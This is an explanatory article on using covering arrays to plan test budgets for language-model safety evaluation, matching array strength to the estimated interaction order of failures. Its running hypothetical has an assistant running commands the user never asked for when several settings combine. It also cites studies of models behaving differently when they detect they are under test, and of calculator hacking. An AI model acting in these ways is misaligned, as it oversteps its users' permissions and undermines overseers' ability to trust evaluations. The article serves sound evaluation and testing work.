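# Choosing covering-array strength and test budgets from the estimated interaction order of failures

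## Factors, combinations and the test budget

Combinatorial testing is a method for choosing tests when a system's behaviour depends on many settings at once. It developed in software and hardware engineering, where a program may run on every operating system and with every database and still crash on one particular pairing. Most systems have too many complete configurations to test them all, so testers look for a short list of configurations that together include every pair of settings, every triple, or every group of four. Such a list is called a covering array, and its strength is the size of the groups it is guaranteed to include.

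A language model may fail only when several settings are combined. For example, an assistant might refuse a harmful request in English, refuse it in Swahili, and then comply in Swahili after twenty turns of conversation with a code tool switched on. The number of settings needed to produce a failure is its interaction order, m. A covering array of strength m includes every combination of m settings, so an evaluator who knew m would know what strength to choose. But evaluators have only an estimate of m, and each increase in strength multiplies the number of tests. They pay for both the response and the grading in every test.

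### An assistant with ten factors

Suppose a tester wants to know when an assistant does something it should not, such as running a command the user never asked for. The tester picks ten features of the situation to vary. Each feature is a factor, and each of its settings is a level.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish | Swahili |
| Persona in the system prompt | none | customer-service agent | fictional character |
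| Prompt length | one sentence | one page | twenty pages |
| Tool access | none | web search | web search and code |
| Topic | medicine | finance | computer security |
| User's stated role | none | student | professional |
| Tone | neutral | friendly | hostile |
| Earlier conversation | none | three turns | twenty turns |
| Requested format | free text | list | JSON |
| Spelling | clean | a few errors | many errors |

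A cell is one setting of all ten factors, such as a one-page request in Spanish from a hostile student about finance, with web search, and so on for the other factors in the table. With k factors of v levels each there are vᵏ cells, here 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A full factorial design tests every cell. The tester's budget, B, is 600 model calls, enough to test about 1% of the cells once each.

The factors are invented, but testers use similar ones. *ASTRAL*, a tool that writes unsafe prompts and grades the replies, varies 14 safety categories, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, for 420 combinations, and Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) suggest adding language as a factor. Ten factors of three levels each are a fairly modest design. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with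 five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run continuously at five seconds a test.

Real factors rarely have the same number of levels, and an array that allows for this is called a mixed-level array. Some combinations of levels also make no sense, and a rule that excludes them is called a constraint. For example, Sorokin and colleagues test an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, and a request for a car repair shop cannot sensibly specify a cuisine. The running example has neither mixed levels nor constraints.

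### Covering combinations instead of cells

A t-way combination fixes one level for each of t factors and leaves the other factors free. For example, "Swahili with code execution" is a two-way combination. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible settings, so the design has 405 two-way combinations. By the same count, it has 3,240 three-way combinations. Both numbers are far below the 59,049 possible cells, and each cell contains 45 two-way and 120 three-way combinations, which a single call tests at once.

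*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) defines a covering array as a table with N rows (the tests) and k columns (the factors) in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row. The number t is the strength. The array below has strength 2 for four on/off factors.

| Test | Web search | Long prompt | Persona | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
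| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | on | on | on |

For web search and long prompt, test 1 has both off, tests 2 and 3 have both on, test 4 has only web search on, and test 5 has only the long prompt on, which covers all four settings of the pair. For persona and typing errors, test 1 has both off, test 2 has only the persona on, test 3 has only the errors on, and tests 4 and 5 have both on. The other four pairs are covered too. Every column is off in test 1, so each pair has a test with both off. In the other four tests, each column is on three times and off once, and no two columns are off in the same test. Any two columns therefore have one test where only the first is on, one where only the second is on, and two where both are on. Covering every pair takes five tests, compared with sixteen for every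 combination of the four factors. Under the rule Colbourn gives for on/off factors at strength 2, four tests would not be enough.

The array guarantees coverage of pairs only. For example, no test in the table has the web search on and both the long prompt and the persona off. The array happens to contain 20 of the 32 three-way combinations that the four factors allow, and the other 12 are untested.

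A covering array is a relaxed form of the older orthogonal array, in which every t-way combination appears equally often. Statisticians want that balance to estimate the effect of each factor, but testers who only need each combination to appear at least once can use fewer rows. For seven on/off factors, JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), part of a statistics package's manual, gives a balanced design with 8 runs and a covering array with 6. An array's index, λ, is the minimum number of rows in which any t-way combination appears. It is 1 for an ordinary covering array and higher when testers want each combination to appear more than once.

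The textbook example of the saving comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. It considers a word processor with ten formatting options (bold, italic, underline and so on), each on or off. Testing every possible configuration would take 1,024 tests, but 13 tests cover all 960 three-way combinations of settings. Colbourn prints a 13-row array of this kind in full.

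A list of 13 tests is worth running if we believe that failures depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of code that fails only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Those two conditions are the triggering combination: the smallest set of factor settings that makes the failure possible, or markedly more likely, whatever the other factors are. Its interaction order is 2. In the running example, suppose the assistant runs unrequested commands when the language is Swahili, the conversation already has twenty turns and code execution is available. If any one of these conditions is missing, the behaviour returns to normal, so m = 3. The trigger is present in 3⁷ = 2,187 cells, or one in 27. An array of strength 3 must include at least one of those cells, even if the tester never suspected that Swahili mattered, whereas an array of strength 2 may include none.

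A failure's interaction order depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors, which is easy to forget when comparing estimates. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. In one case, the model still answered correctly when they only blurred the picture slightly or only swapped some letters in the question for similar-looking characters, but both changes together turned the answer from "Black" to "Brown". If "slight blur" is one level of a single image factor, the failure is two-way. Wan and Wang also consider splitting each change into a type and a severity, which gives four factors, and the same failure can then need up to four settings. A strength-2 array needs all 400 joint conditions under the two-factor description but only 25 rows under the four-factor description, where it guarantees correspondingly less coverage.

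### A cell is not a prompt

The word-processor example assumes that one test is enough to determine the result for a cell. JMP's manual states this assumption explicitly, describing runs as typically deterministic and replicates as wasteful because they give identical results. It isn't safe to assume either of these for a language model.

Many prompts can fit the same cell. Sorokin and colleagues start from a list of settings (a bar, Italian, rated 4, polite tone) and have a language model turn it into a sentence, "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Another run of the generator could word the request differently. *ASTRAL* sets the number of prompts per combination separately from the choice of combinations. A single level can also be worded in several ways. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared giving a model a persona with prompting it in the language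 itself, and tried three phrasings of the persona. The direction of the difference stayed the same across phrasings on 14 of 17 linguistic measures, but its size changed.

The same prompt can also produce different responses, because models usually pick each next word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging prompts by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of them as safe or unsafe. Turning the randomness off helps less than expected. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four models twice on the same prompts, always taking the most likely next word. At most 1% of responses were identical between runs, and the models' ranking by number of unsafe responses changed. The paper attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware that change one word partway through a long response. Wan and Wang saw much less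 variation, probably because their models' answers were at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments) long. When they reran their recorded failures, about 90% failed again, and only 0.3–0.6% of matched passing cases changed.

The triggered failure rate q, which accounts for both kinds of variation, is the probability that one prompt containing the triggering combination produces the failure. A covering array guarantees only that the combination appears. If the Swahili trigger appears in a single row and q is 0.2, a tester who runs that row once has an 80% chance of missing the failure.

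A test budget is divided between the number of cells and the number of calls in each, and evaluators have split it very differently. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt components by running 21 of the 455 permitted configurations on 200 problems each, for a total of 4,200 calls. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) collected 150 outputs per cell. *Imperative Interference* (2026) used strength-2 covering arrays to decide which of 22 system prompt blocks to remove together, and ran every test question three times. With 600 calls, the tester in the running example could run 600 cells once, 200 cells three times, or four cells 150 times.

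### Three uses for 600 calls

How to split the calls also depends on what the tester wants to learn, and there are three different things that evaluators commonly want.

Covering arrays are meant to find at least one example of each failure. One example is enough, however rare the failure, because a developer who has seen it can look for the cause. Average scores hide many such failures. On questions they answered correctly under each change alone, two of Wan and Wang's models failed fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined changes, but 26–29% of those questions had at least one combination that caused a wrong answer.

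Before releasing a system, a developer may care more about failures that testing has not found, and want an upper bound on their probability. The simplest case is a test run with no failures. If one prompt in 100 would produce a harmful response, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299, the figure Kaur (2026) gives for this rate in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Similarly, 600 prompts with no failures rule out rates above about 0.5% with 95% confidence. More often, some failures have already appeared. For that case, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next output fails in a way that no earlier output did. Their bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as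 it is low enough.

Other evaluators want to know how often a known failure will occur once people use the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts picked because they had caused trouble before. One misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, turned up in only 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so a sample of 600 would contain 0.2 cases on average.

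One set of 600 calls cannot serve all three purposes equally well, because they need different samples. Estimating a rate or a ceiling for real use requires prompts that resemble real use. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish software testing, which typically aims to cover the possible inputs evenly, from the testing of AI systems, which aims to cover what users will do. Suppose that Swahili, twenty-turn conversations and code execution each occur in 1% of real use, independently of one another. The combination that triggers the failure then occurs once in a million conversations, and a sample of 600 will almost certainly miss it. Among cells drawn evenly from the design, it occurs once in 27. The even draw is better for finding the failure but very poor for estimating its frequency in real use, because a third of its prompts are in Swahili, compared with 1% in real use.

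Evaluators have four main ways to use a test budget to find failures. They can estimate the interaction order and run a covering array of that strength, or draw cells at random instead of using an array. They can test fewer cells and run several prompts in each. Or they can make the calls in batches and use the failures in one batch to choose the next, as Sorokin and colleagues do with an evolutionary search.

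## How the number of tests grows with strength

Before choosing a strength for a covering array, the tester needs to know how many tests it will require. Mathematicians have an exact formula for the smallest possible array only when every factor has two values and the strength is 2. For other cases, the tester can quickly calculate an upper bound or look up the smallest arrays built so far in published tables. These arrays are usually several times smaller than the bound.

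### An upper bound from random tables

Suppose the tester fills a table of N rows and k columns at random, with all v levels of each factor equally likely. A row contains a given t-way combination, such as Swahili with twenty earlier turns and code execution, only if t entries all take the right level, which happens with probability 1/vᵗ. The rows are independent, so all N of them miss the combination with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

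Write C(k,t) for the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. Each choice has vᵗ settings, so there are C(k,t)·vᵗ combinations to cover, and the expected number that the random table misses is

C(k,t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

Combinations that share a factor are not independent of each other, but expected values add up regardless.

Now make N large enough to bring this expected number below 1. Any particular table misses a whole number of combinations. If every possible table missed at least one, the average would be at least 1. So at least one table misses none, and that table is a covering array with N rows. Solving for N gives the condition

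N > (ln C(k,t) + t·ln v) / ln(vᵗ/(vᵗ − 1)).

The running example has 3,240 combinations at strength 3, and a random row misses any given one with probability 26/27. The expected number missing is 1.007 with 214 rows and 0.97 with 215. Because 0.97 is less than 1, some array of 215 rows must cover every combination. The same calculation gives 51 rows at strength 2 and 785 at strength 4. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018) prove the bound this way in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* and credit it to Stein, Lovász and Johnson.

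The argument shows that a suitable table exists but doesn't produce one. This matters little in practice, because a random table of this size has a fair chance of covering everything, and the tester can draw another if it doesn't. The bigger problem is that the later rows cover few new combinations. After 100 random rows, on average only 74 of the 3,240 combinations are still missing, and the other 115 rows are there to cover those.

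### Stopping early and repairing the table

Sarkar and Colbourn avoid many of those rows by stopping the random draw early and choosing the remaining rows deliberately. A random row covers, on average, one in vᵗ of the combinations still missing. With three levels at strength 3, that means ten new combinations when 270 are missing, but only one when 27 are missing. From that point on, writing one row for each missing combination works at least as well.

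It takes about vᵗ·ln C(k,t) random rows to get down to vᵗ missing combinations, and then at most vᵗ more rows to repair the table. The total is

N ≈ vᵗ · ln C(k,t) + vᵗ.

At strength 3, the running example needs 27 × 4.79 ≈ 129 random rows and up to 27 repair rows, for a total of at most 156 rows instead of 215.

Since ln C(k,t) is less than t·ln k, the array size grows no faster than t·vᵗ·ln k, usually shortened to "vᵗ times log k". Strength is the exponent, the number of levels is its base, and the number of factors appears only inside the logarithm, so adding factors adds far fewer tests than adding levels or strength. For example, doubling the number of factors from 10 to 20 raises the simple bound from 215 rows to 274. Giving each of the original ten factors a fourth level instead raises it to 569, and going to strength 4 instead raises it to 785.

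### Sizes for the running example

Both bounds overestimate the number of tests needed for designs this small. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) tabulates the smallest known arrays for up to ten factors with more than two levels, along with the best proven lower limits on array size. The table below compares these figures with the two bounds, assuming three levels per factor except in the last row.

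| Factors | Strength | Combinations to cover | Simple bound | Two-stage formula | Smallest known array (2010) | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 405 | 51 | 43 | 14 | 13 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,240 | 215 | 156 | 45 | 39 |
| 10 | 4 | 17,010 | 785 | 514 | 159 | 117 |
| 10 | 5 | 61,236 | 2,673 | 1,587 | 483 | 324 |
| 10 | 6 | 153,090 | 8,698 | 4,627 | 1,449 | 972 |
| 20 | 3 | 30,780 | 274 | 217 | not in these tables | not in these tables |
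| 10 (four levels) | 3 | 7,680 | 569 | 370 | 112 | 76 |

The simple bound is between 3.6 and 6 times the size of the smallest known array. For the tester with 600 calls, strength 4 needs too many tests according to the simple bound, but just fits according to the two-stage formula. With the 159-row array, the tester could run every test three times and have 123 calls left. Some of the 2010 sizes may have come down since, which would widen the gap between the simple bound and the smallest known arrays.

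The simple bound is better at predicting how a change to the design will affect the number of tests. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the size of the smallest known array by between 3.0 and 3.5, and the bound by between 3.3 and 4.2. Adding a fourth level multiplies the smallest known size at strength 3 by 2.5 and the bound by 2.6. A tester who has a real array for one strength can therefore estimate the size needed for the next reasonably well by multiplying the array's size by the number of levels, or a little more.

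The closest figure to 20 factors in the same paper is a 57-row array for 15 factors at strength 3. The paper also has a 45-row array for 12 factors and a 51-row array for 14. Deleting a column from a covering array leaves a covering array, so a tester with ten factors can use the 12-factor array and ignore two columns. The running example could therefore gain two factors at strength 3 without needing more tests.

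### What no array can avoid

Any t factors with v levels each have vᵗ joint settings, and each row covers only one of them, so an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ rows. Colbourn extends this lower bound to factors with unequal numbers of levels by multiplying their level counts.

A few arrays have the minimum possible number of rows. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, gives a nine-row array that covers every pair for four three-level factors. With the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, two of the factors run through all nine of their joint settings. A third factor is the sum of those two, and the fourth is the first plus twice the second, both modulo 3. The levels of any two factors then determine the levels of the others, so no pair of settings can appear twice and the nine rows must include all nine pairs.

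Five three-level factors need more rows than the floor at strengths 2 and 3. Colbourn and colleagues give 11 as the exact minimum at strength 2. At strength 3, the floor of 27 rows is enough for four factors, but five need 33. An array with exactly as many rows as the floor must include each combination exactly once, which makes it an orthogonal array. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, calls such arrays rare. For ten factors, the smallest known arrays are 1.6 to 2 times the floor at strengths 2 to 6.

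The floor is still a useful first check on a plan. With three-level factors, it is 729 tests at strength 6, so no algorithm can fit a strength-6 array into 600 calls. With five-level factors, it is 625 at strength 4, so strength 4 doesn't fit that budget either.

A separate argument explains why each increase in strength adds so many tests. In a strength-4 array for the ten factors, the Swahili rows must contain every three-way combination of the other nine factors, because the array has to include each of those combinations together with Swahili. The Swahili rows therefore form a strength-3 array for nine factors, as do the English rows and the Spanish rows, so the whole array is at least three times as large as the smallest such array. According to Colbourn and colleagues, that smaller array needs at least 39 rows, which gives the lower limit of 117 in the table. The lower limits at strengths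 3, 5 and 6 come from the same argument, and they show that multiplying by v at each step isn't a result of crude bounds or poor algorithms.

### Many factors

The logarithm in the bound is necessary because, at strength 2 or more, no two columns of a covering array can be identical. If the columns for tone and spelling matched in every row, no row would combine a neutral tone with many spelling errors. A column of N entries with v levels can take only vᴺ forms, so the number of factors k can't exceed vᴺ, and N must be at least log k divided by log v. By the random-table argument, a multiple of log k is enough. For a fixed strength and number of levels, the smallest array therefore grows in proportion to log k.

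The exact minimum size of a covering array is known for any number of factors only when the factors are on/off and the strength is 2. For k factors, the minimum number of rows is the smallest N for which k is at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Ten on/off factors need 6 rows and a thousand need 14.

For more than two levels, "vᵗ times log k" can greatly overestimate the multiplier on log k. *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (Das and Mészáros, 2018) cites a proof that at strength 2, the minimum number of rows grows as (v/2)·log₂ k when the number of factors is very large. Each doubling of the number of factors then adds v/2 rows, which is 1.5 rows with three levels, compared with about 12 under the simple bound. The error grows with the number of levels because the rule of thumb multiplies log k by v² instead of v/2.

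Replacing the rule with the exact law would be a mistake, because the law describes a limit as the number of factors grows, and ten factors are far from it. For ten three-level factors, the law gives (3/2)·log₂ 10, or about 5 rows, which is below even the floor of 9. The smallest known array has 14. Francetić and Stevens (2015) note in *Asymptotic size of covering arrays* that arrays matching the limit are hard to construct, and that the only family anyone can build is the one for on/off factors.

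Above strength 2, nobody knows exactly how many rows each doubling of the number of factors adds. For strength t and v levels, the best results that Das and Mészáros list put the number between (1/2)·vᵗ⁻¹ and roughly (t − 1)·vᵗ·ln 2, with somewhat tighter upper limits for small cases. For three-level factors at strength 3, the lower limit is 4.5 rows and the tightest upper limit is about 33. Das and Mészáros themselves lowered the upper limit by a factor of about ln v, but their calculations suggest that this helps only with four levels or more.

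The published arrays fall inside that range, towards its lower end. At strength 3 with three levels, the smallest known arrays have:

- 27 rows for four factors and 42 for eight
- 33 rows for six factors and 45 for twelve
- 40 rows for seven factors and 51 for fourteen

Doubling the number of factors thus adds 11 to 15 rows, while the simple bound rises by 59 between ten and twenty factors. An evaluator who includes another feature of the prompt, such as spelling or requested format, can expect it to add very few rows. The number of levels the feature has affects the row count more than whether it is included.

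### Building an array

The smallest arrays for around ten factors mostly come from algebra and long computer searches. Colbourn and colleagues built their 45-row array for twelve factors from 15 starting rows. They made a second set of 15 by raising every entry one level, with level 2 wrapping round to level 0, and made a third set by doing the same to the second. Under this shift, the 27 settings of any three factors fall into nine groups of three, and the starting rows need to contain only one setting from each group. Searching for 15 rows is much easier than searching for 45.

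Other arrays came from simulated annealing, a search method that starts from a table missing some combinations, changes entries at random, and keeps most changes that reduce the number missing. It also accepts some changes that increase that number, to avoid getting stuck. The method works well for small tables but takes too much time and memory for many tables of practical size.

Most general-purpose tools use greedy methods, which *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) reviews. One such method, introduced by the program AETG, adds one row at a time and tries to make each new row cover as many combinations not yet covered as possible. Finding the best row is computationally intractable in general, so AETG examines several promising candidates and takes the best.

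A later version, the density algorithm, chooses each row to cover at least as many missing combinations as a random row would on average. This guarantees a maximum array size smaller than the simple bound, because a row can't cover a fraction of a combination. If a random row would cover 0.2 missing combinations on average, the chosen row still covers at least one. For 20 three-level factors at strength 6, Sarkar and Colbourn calculate that this rounding up alone lowers the guaranteed size from 12,499 rows to 8,117.

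The other common approach is in-parameter-order construction. The program starts with every joint setting of the first t factors. It then adds the next factor as a new column, choosing levels so that the existing rows cover as many combinations as possible, and adds new rows for any combinations still missing. It repeats this until it has added every factor. At each step, it has to track only the combinations that involve the new factor. For the tenth factor in the running example at strength 3, that is 972 of the 3,240 combinations.

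NIST used a program of this type, IPOG-F, to produce a public library of covering arrays. Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* reports that the library holds 21,964 arrays, some of them substantially larger than the smallest known. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* gives both sizes for six-level factors at strength 4. For eight factors, the NIST array has 3,007 rows, and the smallest known in 2010 had 2,044. For ten factors, the figures are 3,713 and 3,287.

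Getting the smaller arrays takes more work. For many years, Charles Colbourn maintained the standard tables of smallest known sizes, covering strengths 2 to 6 and up to 25 levels. The tables disappeared from his university's website in 2025, but Grömping keeps a copy from November 2024. They give only a size and a short note on its source, so the reader has to work out the construction from the note. Grömping has programmed many of the constructions in an R package.

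A tester can therefore plan on the smallest known size only after checking that someone has published the array or a program that builds it. With a budget of a few hundred calls, a 13% to 47% difference in size between a library array and the smallest known one may determine whether the tester can run each test twice.

### Limits at high strength

Greedy methods need a lot of memory and computation when both the strength and the number of factors are high, because they have to track which combinations are still missing. Sarkar and Colbourn give the example of 54 three-level factors at strength 6, which have 18,828,003,285 six-way combinations. Recording whether each is covered would take about 2.4 gigabytes at one bit per combination, and the density algorithm stores further statistics. Each candidate row also contains nearly 26 million combinations that the program may have to look up.

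Generating random rows and then repairing the table avoids most of the storage. The program can check the table one group of six columns at a time and record only the missing combinations. If it finds more than about 729, it discards the table and draws another, so the list stays short no matter how many factors there are.

This method also gives smaller arrays at that scale. For the 54-factor design, the simple bound for random tables is 17,236 rows, and the smallest array anyone had built at the time had 17,197. Sarkar and Colbourn showed that 12,402 random rows plus one row for each remaining gap would need at most 13,162. The simple bound is several times too high for ten factors, but for 54 factors the smallest available array was about 30% larger than the size they proved sufficient.

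Giving each missing combination its own repair row is wasteful, because two combinations can share a row as long as they don't need different levels of the same factor. For 56 factors, Sarkar and Colbourn estimate that sharing rows reduces the total from 13,328 to at most 12,159. When they ran several versions of the two-stage method, they produced arrays smaller than the smallest previously known for many designs with 20 to 60 factors and three to six levels at strengths 5 and 6. Some were less than half the size.

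Software testers who can easily run thousands of tests benefit most from these improvements. At one call per row, the 13,162-row array would need almost 22 times the running example's 600-call budget. With ten three-level factors, strength 4 has only 17,010 combinations to record, so the budget runs out before storage becomes a problem.

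## Setting the strength from the estimated interaction order

A tester who knows the interaction order of a system's failures can run a covering array of strength t instead of every cell and still learn whether any cell fails, provided that every triggering combination has at most t factors and the failure occurs whenever its trigger is present. Any failing cell then contains a trigger of t or fewer settings, and at least one row of the array has those settings and also fails. So if every row passes, every cell in the design would pass. In the running example with t = 3, 45 tests would show whether any of the 59,049 cells fails.

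The main advocates of this view work at NIST. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued that covering all combinations of n factors is "effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing" if no fault needs more than n. The tester needs to know n, but not which factors matter. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023) point out in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that if every row of a strength-t array passes, any remaining fault must involve more than t components. A clean run of hand-picked prompts would not support that kind of conclusion.

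Kuhn and colleagues also require that the factors have a few discrete levels and that the system's behaviour not depend on complicated sequences of events. Language models don't easily meet either condition, because many different texts fit one level and a twenty-turn conversation is itself a sequence of events.

Exceptions to a trigger raise its order too. Suppose the assistant runs unrequested commands in Swahili, after twenty turns, with code execution available, unless the user is hostile. The failure needs those three settings and a neutral or friendly tone, so m = 4. A strength-3 array may include the three settings together in only one row, and that row may have a hostile user, so the array can miss the failure.

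### Evidence from software failures

NIST researchers looked for the highest interaction order that occurs in practice by reading failure reports, mostly between 1999 and 2004. One study covered 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, and 109 of them had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of those 109 failures. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In bug databases for a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Some of the higher counts in these databases may be overestimates, because the researchers interpreted unclear reports conservatively.

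The 2004 study added 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data. In a 2008 article, Kuhn and colleagues reported that a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, at most two settings triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%. They also described an experiment on 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with planted faults. Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults, and tests up to five-way detected all of them.

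NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* reports a maximum interaction order of four to six in six studies and calls the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's later *Our Research Program* extended the claim to thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all of which involved no more than six variables. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule, and its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations.

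The upper end of the range is more consistent than the rest. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise tests could identify 50 to 97% of faults, depending on the investigation. A tester who used the medical-device results to choose the strength for the collision-avoidance module would have run pairwise tests and missed nearly half of the module's faults.

Failure reports are also biased towards low orders, because someone has to run into a failure before anyone can report it. With three equally common levels per factor, a seven-factor trigger is present in only one cell in 2,187. The medical study had to leave out 233 recalls, which may include the failures that were hardest to explain. Even if the remaining 109 are a fair sample, finding none above order 4 only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of such recalls are above it. In response,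 NIST cites several studies in which 4-way to 6-way coverage detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. This is better evidence, but it comes only from systems small enough to test exhaustively.

We also have a reason to expect low orders in ordinary software, since programmers rarely write a condition that tests seven variables at once. A neural network has no such conditions. NIST and Virginia Tech have started a project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, that treats these systems as a separate problem because they depend on data and have large input spaces. The software record is therefore useful as history and as a model of how to collect data on interaction orders, but a tester of language models needs an estimate of m from language models.

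### Fitted order and triggering order

Two kinds of analysis can estimate m, but they use the word "interaction" differently. The covering argument requires m to be the number of settings in a trigger. The closest formal counterpart is Rothman's model of causation, which *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2012) develops. In this model, an outcome has one or more sets of component causes. The outcome occurs when every component of a set is present, and each component is necessary for that set to work. A triggering combination is such a set, except that a language model may fail only some of the time when the set is complete.

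In statistics, an interaction is a term in a fitted model. An analyst who predicts the failure rate from the settings adds an interaction term if the effect of one setting depends on another. The fitted order is the number of factors in the largest term needed to fit the data. The analyst usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure. On this scale, a 50% chance is 0, and adding 4 multiplies the odds of failure by about 55.

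The two orders can be very different. Suppose the assistant's log-odds of running an unrequested command start at −12, and Swahili, twenty earlier turns and code execution each add 4, regardless of the others.

| Settings present | Log-odds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | 0.0006% |
| Any one | −8 | 0.03% |
| Any two | −4 | 1.8% |
| All three | 0 | 50% |

A model with one term per setting fits this table perfectly, so the fitted order is 1. But a tester who can make only a few calls per cell will probably see failures only where all three settings meet. Five calls there have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure, whereas a cell with two of the settings needs 165 calls for a 95% chance. For this tester, m = 3. Using the fitted order as the strength would give an array of three tests, one for each level, which would cover only one in nine of the three-way combinations.

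The table also shows that a triggering order means little without a stated failure rate. The same behaviour is two-way for a tester who wants to find any cell that fails at least 1% of the time, but three-way if the threshold is 10%. Two evaluators with the same measurements can therefore report different orders for the same model.

Additive effects of this sort are common in language models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found that adding up the effects of separate parts of a prompt on the log-odds of an answer explained about three quarters of the variation in a typical case. An evaluator should therefore expect some failures to occur only when several settings are combined, even when a fitted model needs no interaction terms.

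*VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that read images and text, separates additive failures from interaction failures. It compares the original input with versions where only the image, only the text, or both have changed. When only the version with both changes fails, *VLTest* classes the failure as additive if the separate effects on the model's scores already add up to a wrong answer, and as an interaction failure otherwise. For example, suppose the model prefers the correct answer by a margin of 3 on the original and by 1 after either change alone. Each change lowers the margin by 2, so both together should give a margin of −1, a wrong answer, and the failure is additive. A tester still needs both changes to see either kind of failure, so both kinds count as order 2 for choosing a strength.

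A regression can also make the interaction order look too high. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) warns that interaction terms in a regression need not imply a mechanism in which both causes take part. Suppose the failure rate is 1% normally, 50% with Swahili alone, 50% with code execution alone and 75% with both. These are roughly the rates we would see if each setting independently triggered the failure half the time, since neither would trigger it in 25% of runs with both. Adding the effects on the log-odds scale predicts 99% for the pair, so a regression needs a large negative interaction term to fit the 75%. But each setting triggers the failure by itself, so m = 1.

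Whether the data show an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) call changes to an input independent if their success rates multiply. By that definition, the 75% example has almost no interaction, since two success rates of 50% multiply to 25%. The earlier table has a very strong one, since its three separate success rates multiply to 99.9%, but the true combined rate is 50%. Arif and colleagues also trained a model on tests with one or two changes to predict accuracy under three or four, with an aggregate error below 7% on five image and language classification tasks. This is good evidence that low-order tests can predict average accuracy, but individual inputs can still fail only when three changes are combined.

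Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied output format, persona and urgency at three levels each and measured how many of 164 programming problems a model solved. With JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 percentage points lower than the sum of the separate effects predicts. They call this a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the single-factor effects. The result would therefore include any interaction between JSON and the persona alone, so we can't tell from this figure whether the interaction order is 2 or 3.

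A regression without interaction terms cannot reveal an interaction order above 1. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently under test in Indian languages, fits regressions with main effects only, so each language's estimated effect is an average over the levels of the other factors. In the pooled fit, opposite language effects in different models cancelled out, so the study reports each model separately. An interaction order read off the pooled fit would be 1 regardless of how the models behaved.

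A tester who has only a fitted model can still get a triggering order from it. The model predicts a failure rate for each of the 59,049 cells without further calls. The tester marks the cells whose predicted rate exceeds a chosen threshold, then looks for the smallest combinations whose cells are all marked. With a threshold of 10%, this procedure finds the three-way trigger in the table above, even though the fitted order is 1.

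### How much of the next order an array includes

An array of strength t also contains some larger combinations by chance. If the tester isn't sure of m, these count towards the decision. Let π_m be the probability that a failure has order m, and c_m the share of all m-way combinations that the tests include. If every m-way combination is equally likely to be the trigger, the chance that the tests include it is

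π₁·c₁ + π₂·c₂ + π₃·c₃ + … , or the sum of π_m·c_m over all m.

For any m up to the strength of the array, c_m is 1. For larger m, the tester counts the m-way combinations that appear in the tests and divides by the total number of m-way combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on/off factors, which have 24 two-way combinations. The tests include 19 of these, so c₂ is 79%.

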